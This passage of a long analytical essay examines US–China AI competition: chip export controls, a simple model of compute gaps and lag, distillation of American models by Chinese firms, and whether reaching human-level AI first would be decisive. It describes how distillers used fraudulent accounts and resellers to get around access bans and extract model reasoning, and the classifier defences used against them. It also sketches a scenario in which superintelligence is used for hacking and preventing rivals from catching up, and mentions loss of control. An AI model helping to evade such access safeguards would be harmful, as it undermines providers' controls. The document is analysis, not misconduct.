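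China also wanted its own chip industry long before the US export controls. In 2014 its government set a goal of becoming a world leader in all major parts of the industry by 2030. Chan argues that US restrictions on Huawei, followed by the controls of 2022 and 2023, made building that industry much more urgent. Jensen Huang of Nvidia has argued that keeping American chips out of China helps Chinese chipmakers, though his company profits from selling there.

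Beijing's treatment of the H200 suggests that looser US rules wouldn't end China's drive for self-sufficiency. An H200 has about the same processing speed as an H100, so 600,000 of them would provide more compute than all the 950PRs that Huawei planned to make in 2026. If the report from Hong Kong is right, the Chinese government was willing to go without that compute to protect its own industry. However, it might be less worried about relying on American chips if the US government had never cut off the supply.

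The dispute is easier to settle if controls on chips are considered separately from controls on chipmaking machinery. A ban on chip sales gives Huawei more customers, while a ban on sales of lithography machines makes it harder for Huawei to supply those customers. The US government could in principle allow more chip sales to China while still blocking sales of the machines, which would help Chinese AI laboratories now but make it harder for China to replace Nvidia later.

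The new rental rule will help test whether a lack of computing power is holding Chinese firms back. Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more than other Chinese developers on Nvidia chips overseas. If computing power is the constraint, Moonshot's and Alibaba's releases should be delayed more in 2027 than those of DeepSeek, which has been adapting to Huawei's chips. If all three firms are delayed equally, the cause may be something that affects them all, such as better defences against distillation. With only three firms, the result would be suggestive at best.

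A test of self-sufficiency should consider how much computing power Chinese factories deliver each year and whether anyone can train a frontier model on it. Triolo calls 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs. Chan expects Chinese models to fall further behind leading US models while Chinese firms switch to domestic chips, but expects those firms to depend less on foreign suppliers over time.

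Which effect matters more depends on when human-level AI arrives. If it arrives by 2028, Chinese firms will be limited to roughly the chips described here. If it takes until 2050, as the median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey expects, China will have had more than 20 years to build its own chip supply.

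## Can better methods or copying make up for less compute?

In its April 2026 analysis, Epoch AI considers three ways a lab with a tenth of its rival's compute could keep up. It can invent better methods faster than its rival, reproduce methods the rival has already found, or distil the rival's models. Each of these narrows the gap only if it helps the lab more than it helps the rival. If a new method makes both labs twice as efficient, the gap remains tenfold.

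A firm that is behind can catch up somewhat by reproducing its rivals' methods or distilling their models, but it has to invent better methods to take the lead. Epoch AI concludes that all three together probably can't make up for a tenfold shortage of compute, though it says its evidence is limited and a big breakthrough could change that conclusion.

### From a shortage of compute to a lag in months

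A simple model shows how a shortage of compute turns into a lag. It is an illustration, not a forecast. Suppose the leader's compute grows fivefold each year and its algorithmic efficiency threefold, so its effective compute grows fifteenfold. Both rates are close to what researchers at the same institute estimated in 2024. The lag is the time since the leader had as much effective compute as the follower has now:

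lag in years = ln(gap in effective compute) / ln(15)

For a tenfold gap, this gives a lag of 0.85 years, or about 10 months. If distillation lets the follower get three times as much from its compute, the gap in effective compute falls to 3.3-fold and the lag to about five months. The result depends heavily on the size of the compute gap, and estimates of that gap range from fivefold to 100-fold.

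| Compute gap | Lag without distillation | Lag with a threefold gain from distillation |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 7 months | 2 months |
| 10 times | 10 months | 5 months |
| 100 times | 20 months | 16 months |

The most common measured lag is six or seven months. If US firms have ten times as much compute, that lag would mean distillation or better methods give Chinese firms the equivalent of a little over twice their actual compute. But if US firms have only five times as much, the lag would be the same with no help from either. The measured lag therefore can't show how much distillation matters without a better estimate of Chinese compute.

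If both sides' effective compute grows at the same rate, the lag never changes, so the follower has to improve faster to overtake. If its efficiency grows 4.5-fold a year while the leader's grows threefold, it narrows the gap by a factor of 1.5 each year and needs nearly six years to close a tenfold gap. At sixfold a year, it needs just over three. Distillation wouldn't shorten that time much, because a follower that has caught up has no stronger model to copy. A follower can also improve quickly and still fall further behind. If its compute grows fourfold a year while the leader's grows fivefold, and nothing else differs, the lag grows by about a month each year.

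The model has several weaknesses. It treats compute and efficiency as independent, although laboratories need compute to run the experiments that lead to more efficient methods. It assumes smooth growth, but efficiency improves in jumps, and a single tenfold improvement would close the gap at once. It also leaves out the months that firms spend on training and testing before a release, and it assumes that effective compute alone determines how good an AI system is.

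### Inventing faster

Epoch AI thinks richer laboratories probably have an advantage in inventing new methods, because they can run more experiments and pay more for researchers. Some inventions, such as the transformer, also save more compute at larger scale. If a new method cuts the compute needed by half for a small training run but by 80% for a very large one, a laboratory that can afford the large run gains more from the method, even if another laboratory invented it.

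A shortage of chips pushes firms towards risky ideas that save compute. But to make up for having less compute, a follower would have to invent faster than the leader for years, or make one enormous discovery, and stop the leader from copying its methods. Epoch AI notes that original methods worth a tenfold gain in efficiency are rare. It suggests that reasoning models, which came from OpenAI, may be an exception.

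Moonshot's own figures don't point to unusually fast progress. The company says design changes made Kimi K3 about 2.5 times as efficient to scale up as Kimi K2, released a year earlier (李, 2026, *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议*). That is a little slower than the threefold yearly growth assumed for the leader above. But the figure seems to cover only the network's design, so Moonshot's total gain may have been larger once better data and post-training are included.

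DeepSeek's R1 looks like better evidence that a firm can make up for less compute. Epoch AI estimates that training it took 4 × 10^24 calculations, compared with a speculative 4 × 10^25 for OpenAI's o1. If both numbers are right, DeepSeek made up for a tenfold difference in training compute, at least on some benchmarks. But it did so four months after OpenAI had shown that reasoning models worked, so R1 is stronger evidence of how little compute a good team needs to follow another firm's advance than of which firms invent faster.

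### Reproducing what others have found

A lab can learn a rival's methods from papers or gossip, by hiring its researchers, or by studying what its product does. Sometimes just knowing that something is possible helps, because managers will then put people and chips into a problem they would otherwise have avoided.

Epoch AI reports that within seven months, a small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. The team knew only the outline of its design and may have used only half as much compute. On a measure of how well predicted shapes match real ones, their system scored about 80% and AlphaFold 2 about 90%. Several laboratories also built reasoning models within months of o1, and Epoch AI has heard by word of mouth that Anthropic needed only about two weeks.

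The Anthropic rumour, if true, shows why copying is a weak strategy for a Chinese firm. Rich laboratories can copy too, and Chinese methods are especially easy to copy because DeepSeek and Moonshot publish so many of theirs. Researchers also move in both directions. A Chinese firm probably has more to learn from OpenAI than OpenAI has to learn from it, so copying should still help the Chinese firm somewhat more, but it is unlikely to help ten times more.

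Copying also takes time. Even if a follower understood the leader's method on the day of release, it would need perhaps three months to train its own model, and the leader would keep working meanwhile. In practice, the follower must also run experiments to learn which details matter. A firm that relied entirely on copying would always be at least one training run behind.

### How distillation works

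In the original form of distillation, a small "student" model learns to approximate the probabilities that a large "teacher" model gives to every possible next token. After "The capital of Australia is", the teacher might give "Canberra" 90%, "Sydney" 7% and everything else 3%. The small probabilities are useful because they show the student which wrong answers are plausible.

Customers of a closed model normally see only the text it produces. An outside firm that wants to distil the model therefore does something simpler:

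1. It collects many prompts in an area where it wants to improve, such as programming.
2. It sends them to the teacher and saves the answers, with the reasoning if it can get it.
3. It throws out bad answers, for example programs that fail their tests.
4. It trains its own pretrained model to predict the remaining answers, token by token.

The reasoning is the most valuable part of a model's output to copy. A correct answer to a hard mathematics problem may be a single number, whereas the reasoning gives the student model every step towards it. That is why American firms try to hide their models' full reasoning from customers.

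A stronger model can also help with reinforcement learning by writing practice problems for the student, or by grading the student's attempts when no program can check them. The student then learns partly by trial and error, so it isn't limited to imitating the teacher's answers.

In January 2025, DeepSeek gave the best-known public demonstration of training one model on another's output. It trained several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on a set of 800,000 examples (about 4 billion tokens), much of it produced by R1. DeepSeek's paper describes ordinary training on written examples, which outsiders could do too, although Epoch AI says the models learned from R1's full probabilities. The results depended on the size of the model being trained.

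| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME (hard competition mathematics) | MATH (easier competition mathematics) | GPQA (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

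R1 has 671 billion parameters in total, about 20 times as many as the largest student. That student kept most of R1's ability on all three tests. The smallest student still did well on MATH, but its GPQA score was not far above the 25% that guessing would give on four-option questions. Distillation seems to transfer skill at solving familiar kinds of problems more easily than broad knowledge.

DeepSeek also tried reinforcement learning directly on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, without R1's examples. That model scored 47% on AIME, compared with 72.6% for the distilled one. For a firm with few chips, copying a strong model was the better choice. But DeepSeek wrote in the same paper that going beyond the current limits of AI might still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

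### How much compute distillation saves

Epoch AI calculates that on MATH, the distilled Qwen models matched models that had used roughly hundreds of times more pretraining compute, a saving it puts at "multiple orders of magnitude". On GPQA the saving was only several-fold. The MATH result alone would make distillation appear good enough to erase the American advantage, but the large difference between the two results suggests that a single benchmark is a poor guide to the overall gain.

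Broader evidence suggests that distillation can reduce the compute needed by a factor of several. The Allen Institute's Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one part of its training method, so it accounts for at most a sixfold reduction. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini is probably several times smaller than GPT-5, yet voters preferred GPT-5's answers only about 56% of the time. Mini models do noticeably worse on other tests, especially those that require a lot of knowledge.

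Epoch AI guesses that distillation shrinks a tenfold compute gap by a factor of several but doesn't close it, and the threefold gain in the model above is based on that guess. Of the three routes, only distillation clearly favours the poorer laboratory, since the leader has no better model to learn from. But Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, points out that reasoning well in many settings usually takes large-scale reinforcement learning. A firm that distils still has to build practice environments and pay for that training.

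US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent drew a stronger conclusion in September 2026, saying "The Chinese distill our models and they can never get ahead of us," according to Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). He is right about a firm that only imitates one teacher. But a student can combine the strengths of several teachers and continue with reinforcement learning after it has learned all it can from them. A firm that saves compute by distilling can also use that compute for original research. So a firm that distills can still get ahead, though not through distillation itself.

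### The accusations against Chinese firms

In February 2026, OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions to collect its models' outputs, according to Just Security, a national-security law journal. On 23 February, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese firms of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the firms allegedly went through resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the firms' requests with those of ordinary customers.

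| Firm | Exchanges with Claude | Some of the abilities targeted | Rough number of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers | 1.5 billion |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Coding, tool use, computer vision | 34 billion |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding, tool use | 130 billion |

The last column assumes 10,000 tokens per exchange, which is Lambert's guess and is also used by Epoch AI. On that assumption, MiniMax collected over 30 times as much text as DeepSeek had used to distil R1, and Lambert thinks this much could meaningfully improve a model's post-training. DeepSeek, the most famous of the three, accounted for less than 1% of the exchanges. If the amount of copying determined a model's quality, MiniMax should have been far ahead of DeepSeek. However, the table covers only copying from Anthropic's models, and only by the accounts that Anthropic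 found.

Anthropic says it traced the accounts through internet addresses, payment methods and other data, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It also says MiniMax redirected nearly half of its requests to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. If so, a company that copies a rival's models can start collecting data from a better one almost as soon as it comes out.

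Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, warned in April that distillation let foreign firms release models that seemed to match American ones at a fraction of the cost. In July, days after Moonshot released Kimi K3, he accused the company of distilling Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to make it.

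On 8 September 2026, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distilling American AI models. The agencies said distillation formed "the core—not merely a supplement" of the firms' development strategy, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*. They said Moonshot had distilled 18 American models, and that the Chinese government probably knew about the distillation.

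Grok 4 can't have contributed to the original R1, although CyberScoop lists it among the models that DeepSeek used to produce training data for R1 and another model. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, six months after R1. Fable 5 came out only weeks before Kimi K3, so Moonshot could have used its outputs only in the last part of K3's training. Those outputs may have improved the finished model, but they can't explain how Moonshot pretrained a model with 2.8 trillion parameters.

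### What the firms and their defenders say

Moonshot denied the claim about Kimi K3 before Kratsios made his accusation. On 21 July, Huang Zhenxin, who runs its business with corporate customers, said K3's progress came from original changes to its design and not from distilling existing models, as 李 reports. According to the same article, Dean Ball of OpenAI, who attacked Moonshot's release of the model's weights, accepted that distillation could not account for K3's performance. Since Ball works for a competitor, his concession is stronger evidence than Moonshot's denial.

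*AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that researchers complained about the lack of evidence. Some evidence was public, but it was ambiguous. The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* reports that Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety group Redwood Research, found that K3 called itself Claude in a significant share of its answers. Training on Claude's outputs could easily cause this, but so could training on the many conversations with Claude that people have posted online.

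Anthropic later accused DeepSeek and Moonshot of sending some of their own users' requests to Claude, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US*. If that is true, an answer that seems to come from Moonshot's Kimi in such tests may really come from Claude. Outsiders can avoid this problem by downloading Kimi's weights and running the model themselves.

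China's Commerce Ministry rejected the agencies' statement the next day. It called distillation a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, and said American developers had disclosed distilling Chinese models, according to National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026). The state-run Global Times objected in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that the agencies had provided no evidence. Moonshot declined to comment to the news agency AFP, according to The Straits Times' *China says US accusations of AI theft are ‘groundless’*.

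In its reply, the ministry doesn't answer the narrower charge that the firms used fake accounts to get around bans. Distillation can be a normal technique and still break a contract. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, a US think tank, makes this distinction in The Korea Times, though she also calls the claims "still contested allegations".

Several Chinese firms probably distilled American models on a large scale. Anthropic's account is specific, OpenAI made a similar complaint, and the firms had an obvious reason to do it. It is much less certain that distillation is the core of their strategy, because that claim doesn't fit well with the firms' published inventions or with the amount of reinforcement learning that a strong reasoning model needs. Anthropic also has an interest in that claim, because it competes with these firms and supports export controls. It argues that people mistake the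 results of distillation for proof that Chinese firms can overcome the controls through innovation.

### Defences against distillation

Anthropic first defended against copying by looking for suspicious patterns, such as thousands of nearly identical prompts from accounts that shared a payment method. In April 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic began sharing information about copying attempts through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, according to The Insider. The security writer Tom Uren doubted that the US government's plan would frighten Chinese laboratories (*U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, 2026).

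Anthropic introduced tougher defences in October. Its *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) says early evidence shows that distillers are collecting about 90–99% less data. According to the Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*, the company now restricts moving Claude's reasoning between accounts and uses a two-stage classifier to block attempts to extract it. It also bans or limits persistent offenders and charges them for blocked requests. Anthropic says it has turned away a significant amount of revenue as a result.

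If MiniMax's estimated 130 billion tokens fell by 90%, the remaining 13 billion might still be enough to be useful, since that is about three times as much as DeepSeek used to distil R1. A 99% cut would leave 1.3 billion, which might not be enough. The comparison is rough, because Anthropic's October figure is about reasoning, while the earlier total includes every kind of text.

The estimate is also Anthropic's own, and the company can't count what it fails to detect. Distillers can turn to other firms' models or keep using the data they already have. Epoch AI notes that frontier laboratories could keep their strongest models private. That would be the best protection, but the laboratories would lose the income from selling them.

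The defences show early signs of working. They seem to have helped delay Z.ai's GLM-5.5, and Tom's Hardware cites a report that DeepSeek is struggling with them too. In the simple model, losing a threefold gain from distillation would lengthen the lag from five months to ten. The lag wouldn't grow all at once, because Chinese firms can train their next models partly on outputs they collected before October. The increase would also be hard to separate from the effect of the November rule on renting chips.

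### AI that speeds up AI research

AI labs increasingly use their own models to write code, run experiments and look for better methods. In April 2026, Epoch AI called the gains "maybe noticeable but not game-changing", but expected that to change within a few years. It warned that the gap in ability could then widen even if the gap in compute stayed the same.

A firm with more compute can run more copies of an AI researcher and give them more chips for their experiments. A firm with a better model also has better AI researchers, including unreleased versions that other firms can't distil. US firms currently have both advantages.

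AI companies have published some figures on how much AI speeds up their own work. Google DeepMind reported in May 2025 that AlphaEvolve, a system that uses language models to write and improve programs, had made one important part of Gemini's software 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, who estimated that Claude made them about 50% more productive. More than half said they could fully hand over no more than a fifth of their work to Claude.

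However, people are not good at judging how much AI speeds them up. METR, a research group that measures the abilities of AI systems, ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced programmers in early 2025. The programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, but believed afterwards that it had made them 20% faster. Models have improved so much since then that the slowdown may well have disappeared. The trial is still a good reason to distrust estimates from a laboratory's own staff, particularly when the laboratory sells the product.

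Faster programming doesn't speed up research by the same amount. Suppose a project spends 40% of its time writing code and 60% waiting for experiments. If AI makes the coding five times faster, the project takes 68% as long as before, so it is only about one and a half times as fast. Waiting for experiments then takes up nearly 90% of the remaining time, and more chips are the most direct way to shorten the wait. Automating the coding could therefore make a shortage of compute more damaging than it is now.

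Chinese firms could benefit if AI systems become good at finding ways to save compute. A few thousand chips might then be enough to discover something important, and the firms wouldn't need to match American salaries. They could also copy what American systems discover once the details leak. But an American firm whose AI makes useful discoveries every week would have even less reason to publish them.

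The usual measure of the gap, the follower's lag in months, may become misleading at that point. Take the earlier model with a tenfold gap, and suppose that AI raises the leader's yearly growth in efficiency from threefold to sixfold, but the follower's only to fourfold. After one year, the leader has 15 times as much effective compute as the follower. Yet the lag has shrunk from about ten months to nine and a half, because the leader's effective compute now grows faster. After two years, the leader has 22 times as much, and the lag is still only 11 months.

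## Are the two countries pursuing the same goal, and does being first matter?

When we compare the two countries' chips and methods, we assume that both have the same goal. Several leading Chinese firms want to build human-level AI, as OpenAI and Anthropic do. The Chinese government has so far cared more about putting existing AI to use throughout the economy, though it has begun to pay more attention to general AI.

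### What the Chinese state wants

The State Council's 2017 plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 includes some ambitious research, such as "hybrid enhanced intelligence", which combines human and machine thinking. But Chinese leaders mostly define success in economic terms. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) reports that they want AI to be a $100 billion industry by 2030 and to add more than $1 trillion to other industries. According to ECNS's *AI push moves innovation into everyday life* (2026), the industry ministry expected the core AI industry to have passed $172.6 billion in 2025. If both figures count the same kinds of business, China beat its $100 billion target five years early, without human-level AI.

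In 2025, China's government launched AI Plus, a plan for using AI in factories, schools, hospitals and laboratories. The plan does not mention AGI or superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Its most urgent aims are to boost the economy and cope with an ageing population.

The latest Five-Year Plan, published in March 2026, commits China to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", wording that Transformer considers too cautious to show support for any particular approach. The Chinese term, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, is also vaguer than the English one. It translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", so an official who uses it may mean a versatile chatbot, not a machine that matches people at everything.

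The Chinese state is spending a lot on AI. Enikos' *Σι Τζινπίνγκ*, which summarises a *New York Times* article, cites an estimate that state-guided funds put over $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023, an average of nearly $8 billion a year. In 2025 the government and state banks promised hundreds of billions more. But this money has to cover everything from chips to robots, while four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026.

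Official language became more urgent in 2026. In September a top Chinese official described AI as the main battleground of the rivalry with the United States, according to Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026). In November *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published a warning that an "intelligence explosion" could produce AI that threatens human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) notes that some people may read the warning as the journal's own view, not a change of policy. Still, the warning suggests that some people close to the leadership take very advanced AI more seriously than the AI Plus policy implies.

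*Superpowers and AGI*, an August 2026 report from the Center for a New American Security, concludes that general AI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing. But general AI is not yet the guiding goal for China's AI community that it is for Silicon Valley, and it might never be.

### What the firms want

The heads of China's leading AI developers sound more like their American rivals. DeepSeek describes itself as "dedicated to making AGI a reality". In June 2026, Semafor's *Chinese AI firms scale aggressively to compete with US* reported that the company hoped to at least double the size of every department and become a "driving force" in developing AGI.

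Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, told the company's cloud conference in September 2025 that human-level AI was only a starting point and the ultimate goal was superintelligence. Yang Zhilin, who founded Moonshot, has said his company's goal is AGI. One of his milestones is a system that keeps improving itself without human input.

Li (2026) reports in *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* that Tang Jie of Z.ai calls this recursive self-improvement a critical path to AGI. In September 2026 Z.ai said it would put about 60% of the net proceeds of a $5 billion fundraising into its next GLM models and a "fully self-training system", according to CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve*. That comes to almost $3 billion.

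The same month, researchers from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and other institutions published a five-stage road map for self-improving AI, without a timetable. At the first stage, an AI system only carries out improvements that engineers have designed. Later, it chooses how to upgrade itself and works out what new information it needs. At the last stage, it improves the methods it uses to improve itself.

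Founders can state ambitions without committing any money, and those who are raising funds have a reason to do so. Qian complains that Americans often mistake Chinese ambitions for achievements. Z.ai's spending plan is better evidence because it commits money. Some executives sound more like the government, such as Huang Xiaozhen of MiniMax, who expects AI to become "like water, electricity or coal".

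The difference between the countries looks smaller if we compare governments with governments and firms with firms. Some of Trump's officials have also doubted that human-level AI is the goal. Transformer quotes his adviser Sriram Krishnan, who called the idea that human-level AI was imminent "a distraction". David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, said that winning meant getting the world to run on American technology, which is a goal about adoption, much like Beijing's. Trump's own view in September 2026 was "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", according to CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*, but he didn't say what winning would involve.

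### Is there a race?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, argues that the race narrative began as a fiction and largely remains one. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes his point that a race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win. In The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025), he and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, say the race to human-level AI is between US companies. They say most of China's influential policy advisers doubted that human-level AI was imminent. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke also saw no sign of a Chinese crash programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb.

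Some Americans do seem to have exaggerated. In 2017, Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars in public money to compete with it. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. Transformer took the story from the *New Yorker*. One of Ó hÉigeartaigh's co-authors wrote the Transformer article, so it isn't independent support for his view.

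But a story that was false in 2017 can come true later. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke wrote a year before Z.ai announced plans for a self-training system. Their argument is still strong for the Chinese state but is now weaker for Chinese firms. A firm such as DeepSeek could also build human-level AI first without the government making it a national goal.

In *China is running multiple AI races*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks Chinese firms are mostly competing on efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical products, rather than on reaching human-level AI. One way to improve efficiency is quantization, or storing a model's parameters less precisely. A trillion parameters take up two terabytes at 16 bits each but only half a terabyte at four bits, so the same chips can hold a model four times as large. In adoption, Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads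 on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. In physical products, ByteDance has launched a phone with an assistant that can operate apps by itself, and several Chinese firms are trying to mass-produce humanoid robots.

Chan attributes this pattern to government policy and shortages of chips and money. However, these contests overlap with the race to human-level AI. A firm that gets more performance from each chip has more effective compute, whatever its goal. Adoption brings revenue and data. Robots would also help if AI needs to act in the physical world to become generally intelligent.

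Some researchers at CSET, the Georgetown think tank that published the report on Chinese alternatives to language models, say several top Chinese scientists believe that. CSET argues that China is pursuing general AI and wide adoption at the same time. On this view, the two goals support each other because AI systems used in factories and cities can learn from what happens there.

### The Wuhan programme

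*Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) describes the inland city of Wuhan as the test site for this idea. In 2021 the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, Huawei and a local development zone announced a general AI platform for the city's industry. The city's AI computing centre reportedly had 300 corporate customers by September 2024.

In 2022 a group led by Peking University set up an institute in the same zone to build a "large-scale social simulator". Its chief scientist is Zhu Songchun, the critic of language models who also runs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence. The simulator combines data on individuals, groups and public services into a virtual society of millions of people who interact in a 3D environment. Officials could use it to test a policy before imposing it, or to look for early signs of trouble.

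The developers also hope that AI will become more intelligent by learning from this activity. Zhu's built-in values are supposed to motivate it to explore its surroundings and to keep it in line with the Communist Party. A more intelligent system would run the city better and learn more from doing so. China's main research funding agency included this kind of simulation in its 2025 guide for general AI projects.

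Most of Hannas and colleagues' evidence comes from the developers, officials and Chinese news reports, and none of it is a test in which the simulator made an AI system more capable. The name of the Wuhan General Artificial Intelligence Platform is also weak evidence, since the Chinese term can just mean "general-purpose".

Wuhan's computing power is also modest. The AI computing centre had 400 petaflops in September 2024, about as much as 400 Nvidia H100 chips if the figure refers to 16-bit calculations. The whole city was expected to reach 30 exaflops in 2025, or about 30,000 H100s, shared among many users. OpenAI used more than 100,000 graphics processors to train Astra. Zhu may not need as many, because his approach is meant to achieve "small data, big tasks". That makes it hard to tell from the spending alone whether Wuhan is seriously attempting to build human-level AI or building a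 tool for running a city.

### What would settle the dispute?

The clearest sign of a national race would be a state-funded training run as large as the biggest American ones. Transformer reports that the Chinese government has made no concerted move to centralise compute, which a state-led attempt to scale up language models would require. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) write that they don't yet see the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race.

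Beijing's decisions about chips and open models also suggest that it doesn't think human-level AI is both less than two years away and decisive. A government that thought so would probably have let its firms import the H200s that were reportedly waiting in Hong Kong. It would also have a strong reason to stop them publishing weights that Americans can download, but Beijing has championed open models, as The Wire China notes.

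There is some evidence on the other side. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* cites a Reuters report that China has told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States because of security concerns. The government may be protecting knowledge it considers vital, or it could just fear that the United States will arrest the AI leaders.

A secret programme is possible, but 100,000 good chips would be hard to hide in a country where laboratories are short of them. If Beijing moved chips from Alibaba and Tencent to a single laboratory, or ordered firms to keep their best models private for security reasons, that would be strong evidence that its goal had changed.

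### Why being first might be decisive

Even if both countries are racing, winning matters only if the winner gains something that the loser can't soon get too. The usual argument that it would goes like this:

1. Human-level AI can do AI research, so whoever has it can run thousands of copies as researchers.
2. These copies build better AI, which builds still better AI, until the result is superintelligence.
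3. Its owner uses it to break into rivals' computers, design new weapons and perhaps disable their nuclear forces.
4. The owner then prevents anyone else from catching up.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a version of this argument in 2024 and urged the United States to compete fiercely. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reject that conclusion in *Against racing to AGI*. They report that Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, both say a more democratic world depends on democracies reaching human-level AI before authoritarian states do.

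The second step is crucial because it could turn a lead of a few months into a much larger one. Suppose a US firm builds human-level AI seven months before a Chinese firm, and its AI immediately speeds up progress:

leader's progress before the follower arrives = lag × speed-up

| Speed-up | Progress in seven months, measured at the old pace |
|---|---|
| None | 7 months |
| 3 times | 21 months |
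| 10 times | Nearly 6 years |

If the Chinese firm then speeds up by the same amount, it will still be seven months behind, but those seven months will represent nearly six years of progress at the old pace.

Some people who study the question consider a tenfold speed-up in technological progress plausible. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, think a century of technological progress in a decade is likely if developers keep scaling AI without agreeing to slow down. In a 2023 survey of AI experts, more than half gave at least even odds that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. But these are opinions about something nobody has observed, and shortages of chips and slow experiments could keep the speed-up much smaller.

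### Why it might not be

Even a lead of several years may not be decisive. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years, but it did not prevent the Soviet Union from testing one in 1949. Supporters of the argument could reply that the United States had few bombs at first and chose not to attack. But that means an advantage lasts only if the leader is willing to use it against its rival, and China already has nuclear weapons.

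A superintelligent system might help its owner track submarines and mobile missiles or build a perfect missile defence. James Fearon, a political scientist, argues that countermeasures could defeat such efforts and that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. Rendall and colleagues respond that people trying to predict what superintelligence could do may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. Their reply is a good reason to doubt Fearon's confidence, but it doesn't justify confidence that superintelligence would succeed.

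Copying could also shorten the lead. An article in Lawfare, a publication on national security law, argues that AI competition has no finish line and that knowledge leaks quickly through copying and distillation. CNAS recommends that the United States prepare to steal human-level AI if China builds it first, which makes sense only if the country behind can catch up. A country that stole a model's weights would still need enough chips to run the model on a large scale.

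CNAS also points out that human-level AI doesn't automatically give a country power. The country has to find valuable tasks that the system can do more cheaply than the alternatives. This may take a long time, because people have to change how factories, armies and offices work. The need for these changes might even favour China if it reached human-level AI second. VandeHei (2026), in *Inside China's mind on AI*, describes Chinese officials as intent on getting AI used at every level of the economy.

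The think tank CNAS describes five ways human-level AI could change the balance between the two countries: faster economic growth, influence over the information people see, new military capabilities, loss of control of the AI, and political effects. Loss of control and political upheaval could leave the country that gets there first worse off. CNAS calls its work "informed speculation" and assumes that human-level AI exists or soon will.

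Rivals might also act before they are overtaken. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* points out that an effort to gain a decisive advantage may look worthwhile only if other countries' reactions are ignored. China could respond to an American lead with cyberattacks or, in an extreme case, strikes on data centres. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear power over apparently harmless research, but they think the danger would be much greater if the rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself.

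### When a lead of months would matter

A short lead is useful only if the leading country can exploit it before its rival catches up. If the lead is seven months and building a new fleet takes ten years, the rival will have similar AI for more than nine of those years. An attack on computer networks might take only weeks. A short lead is therefore most dangerous when software alone can do the damage and the victim can't retaliate. It also matters more if AI can greatly speed up research without new chips, and if the leader can keep its models from being stolen.

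The leader would also have to know that it was ahead. CNAS warns that human-level AI may not arrive at a single, observable moment. If it arrives gradually, with each country ahead at different tasks, neither may be sure which is first. That uncertainty would make an attack that relies on superior AI risky.

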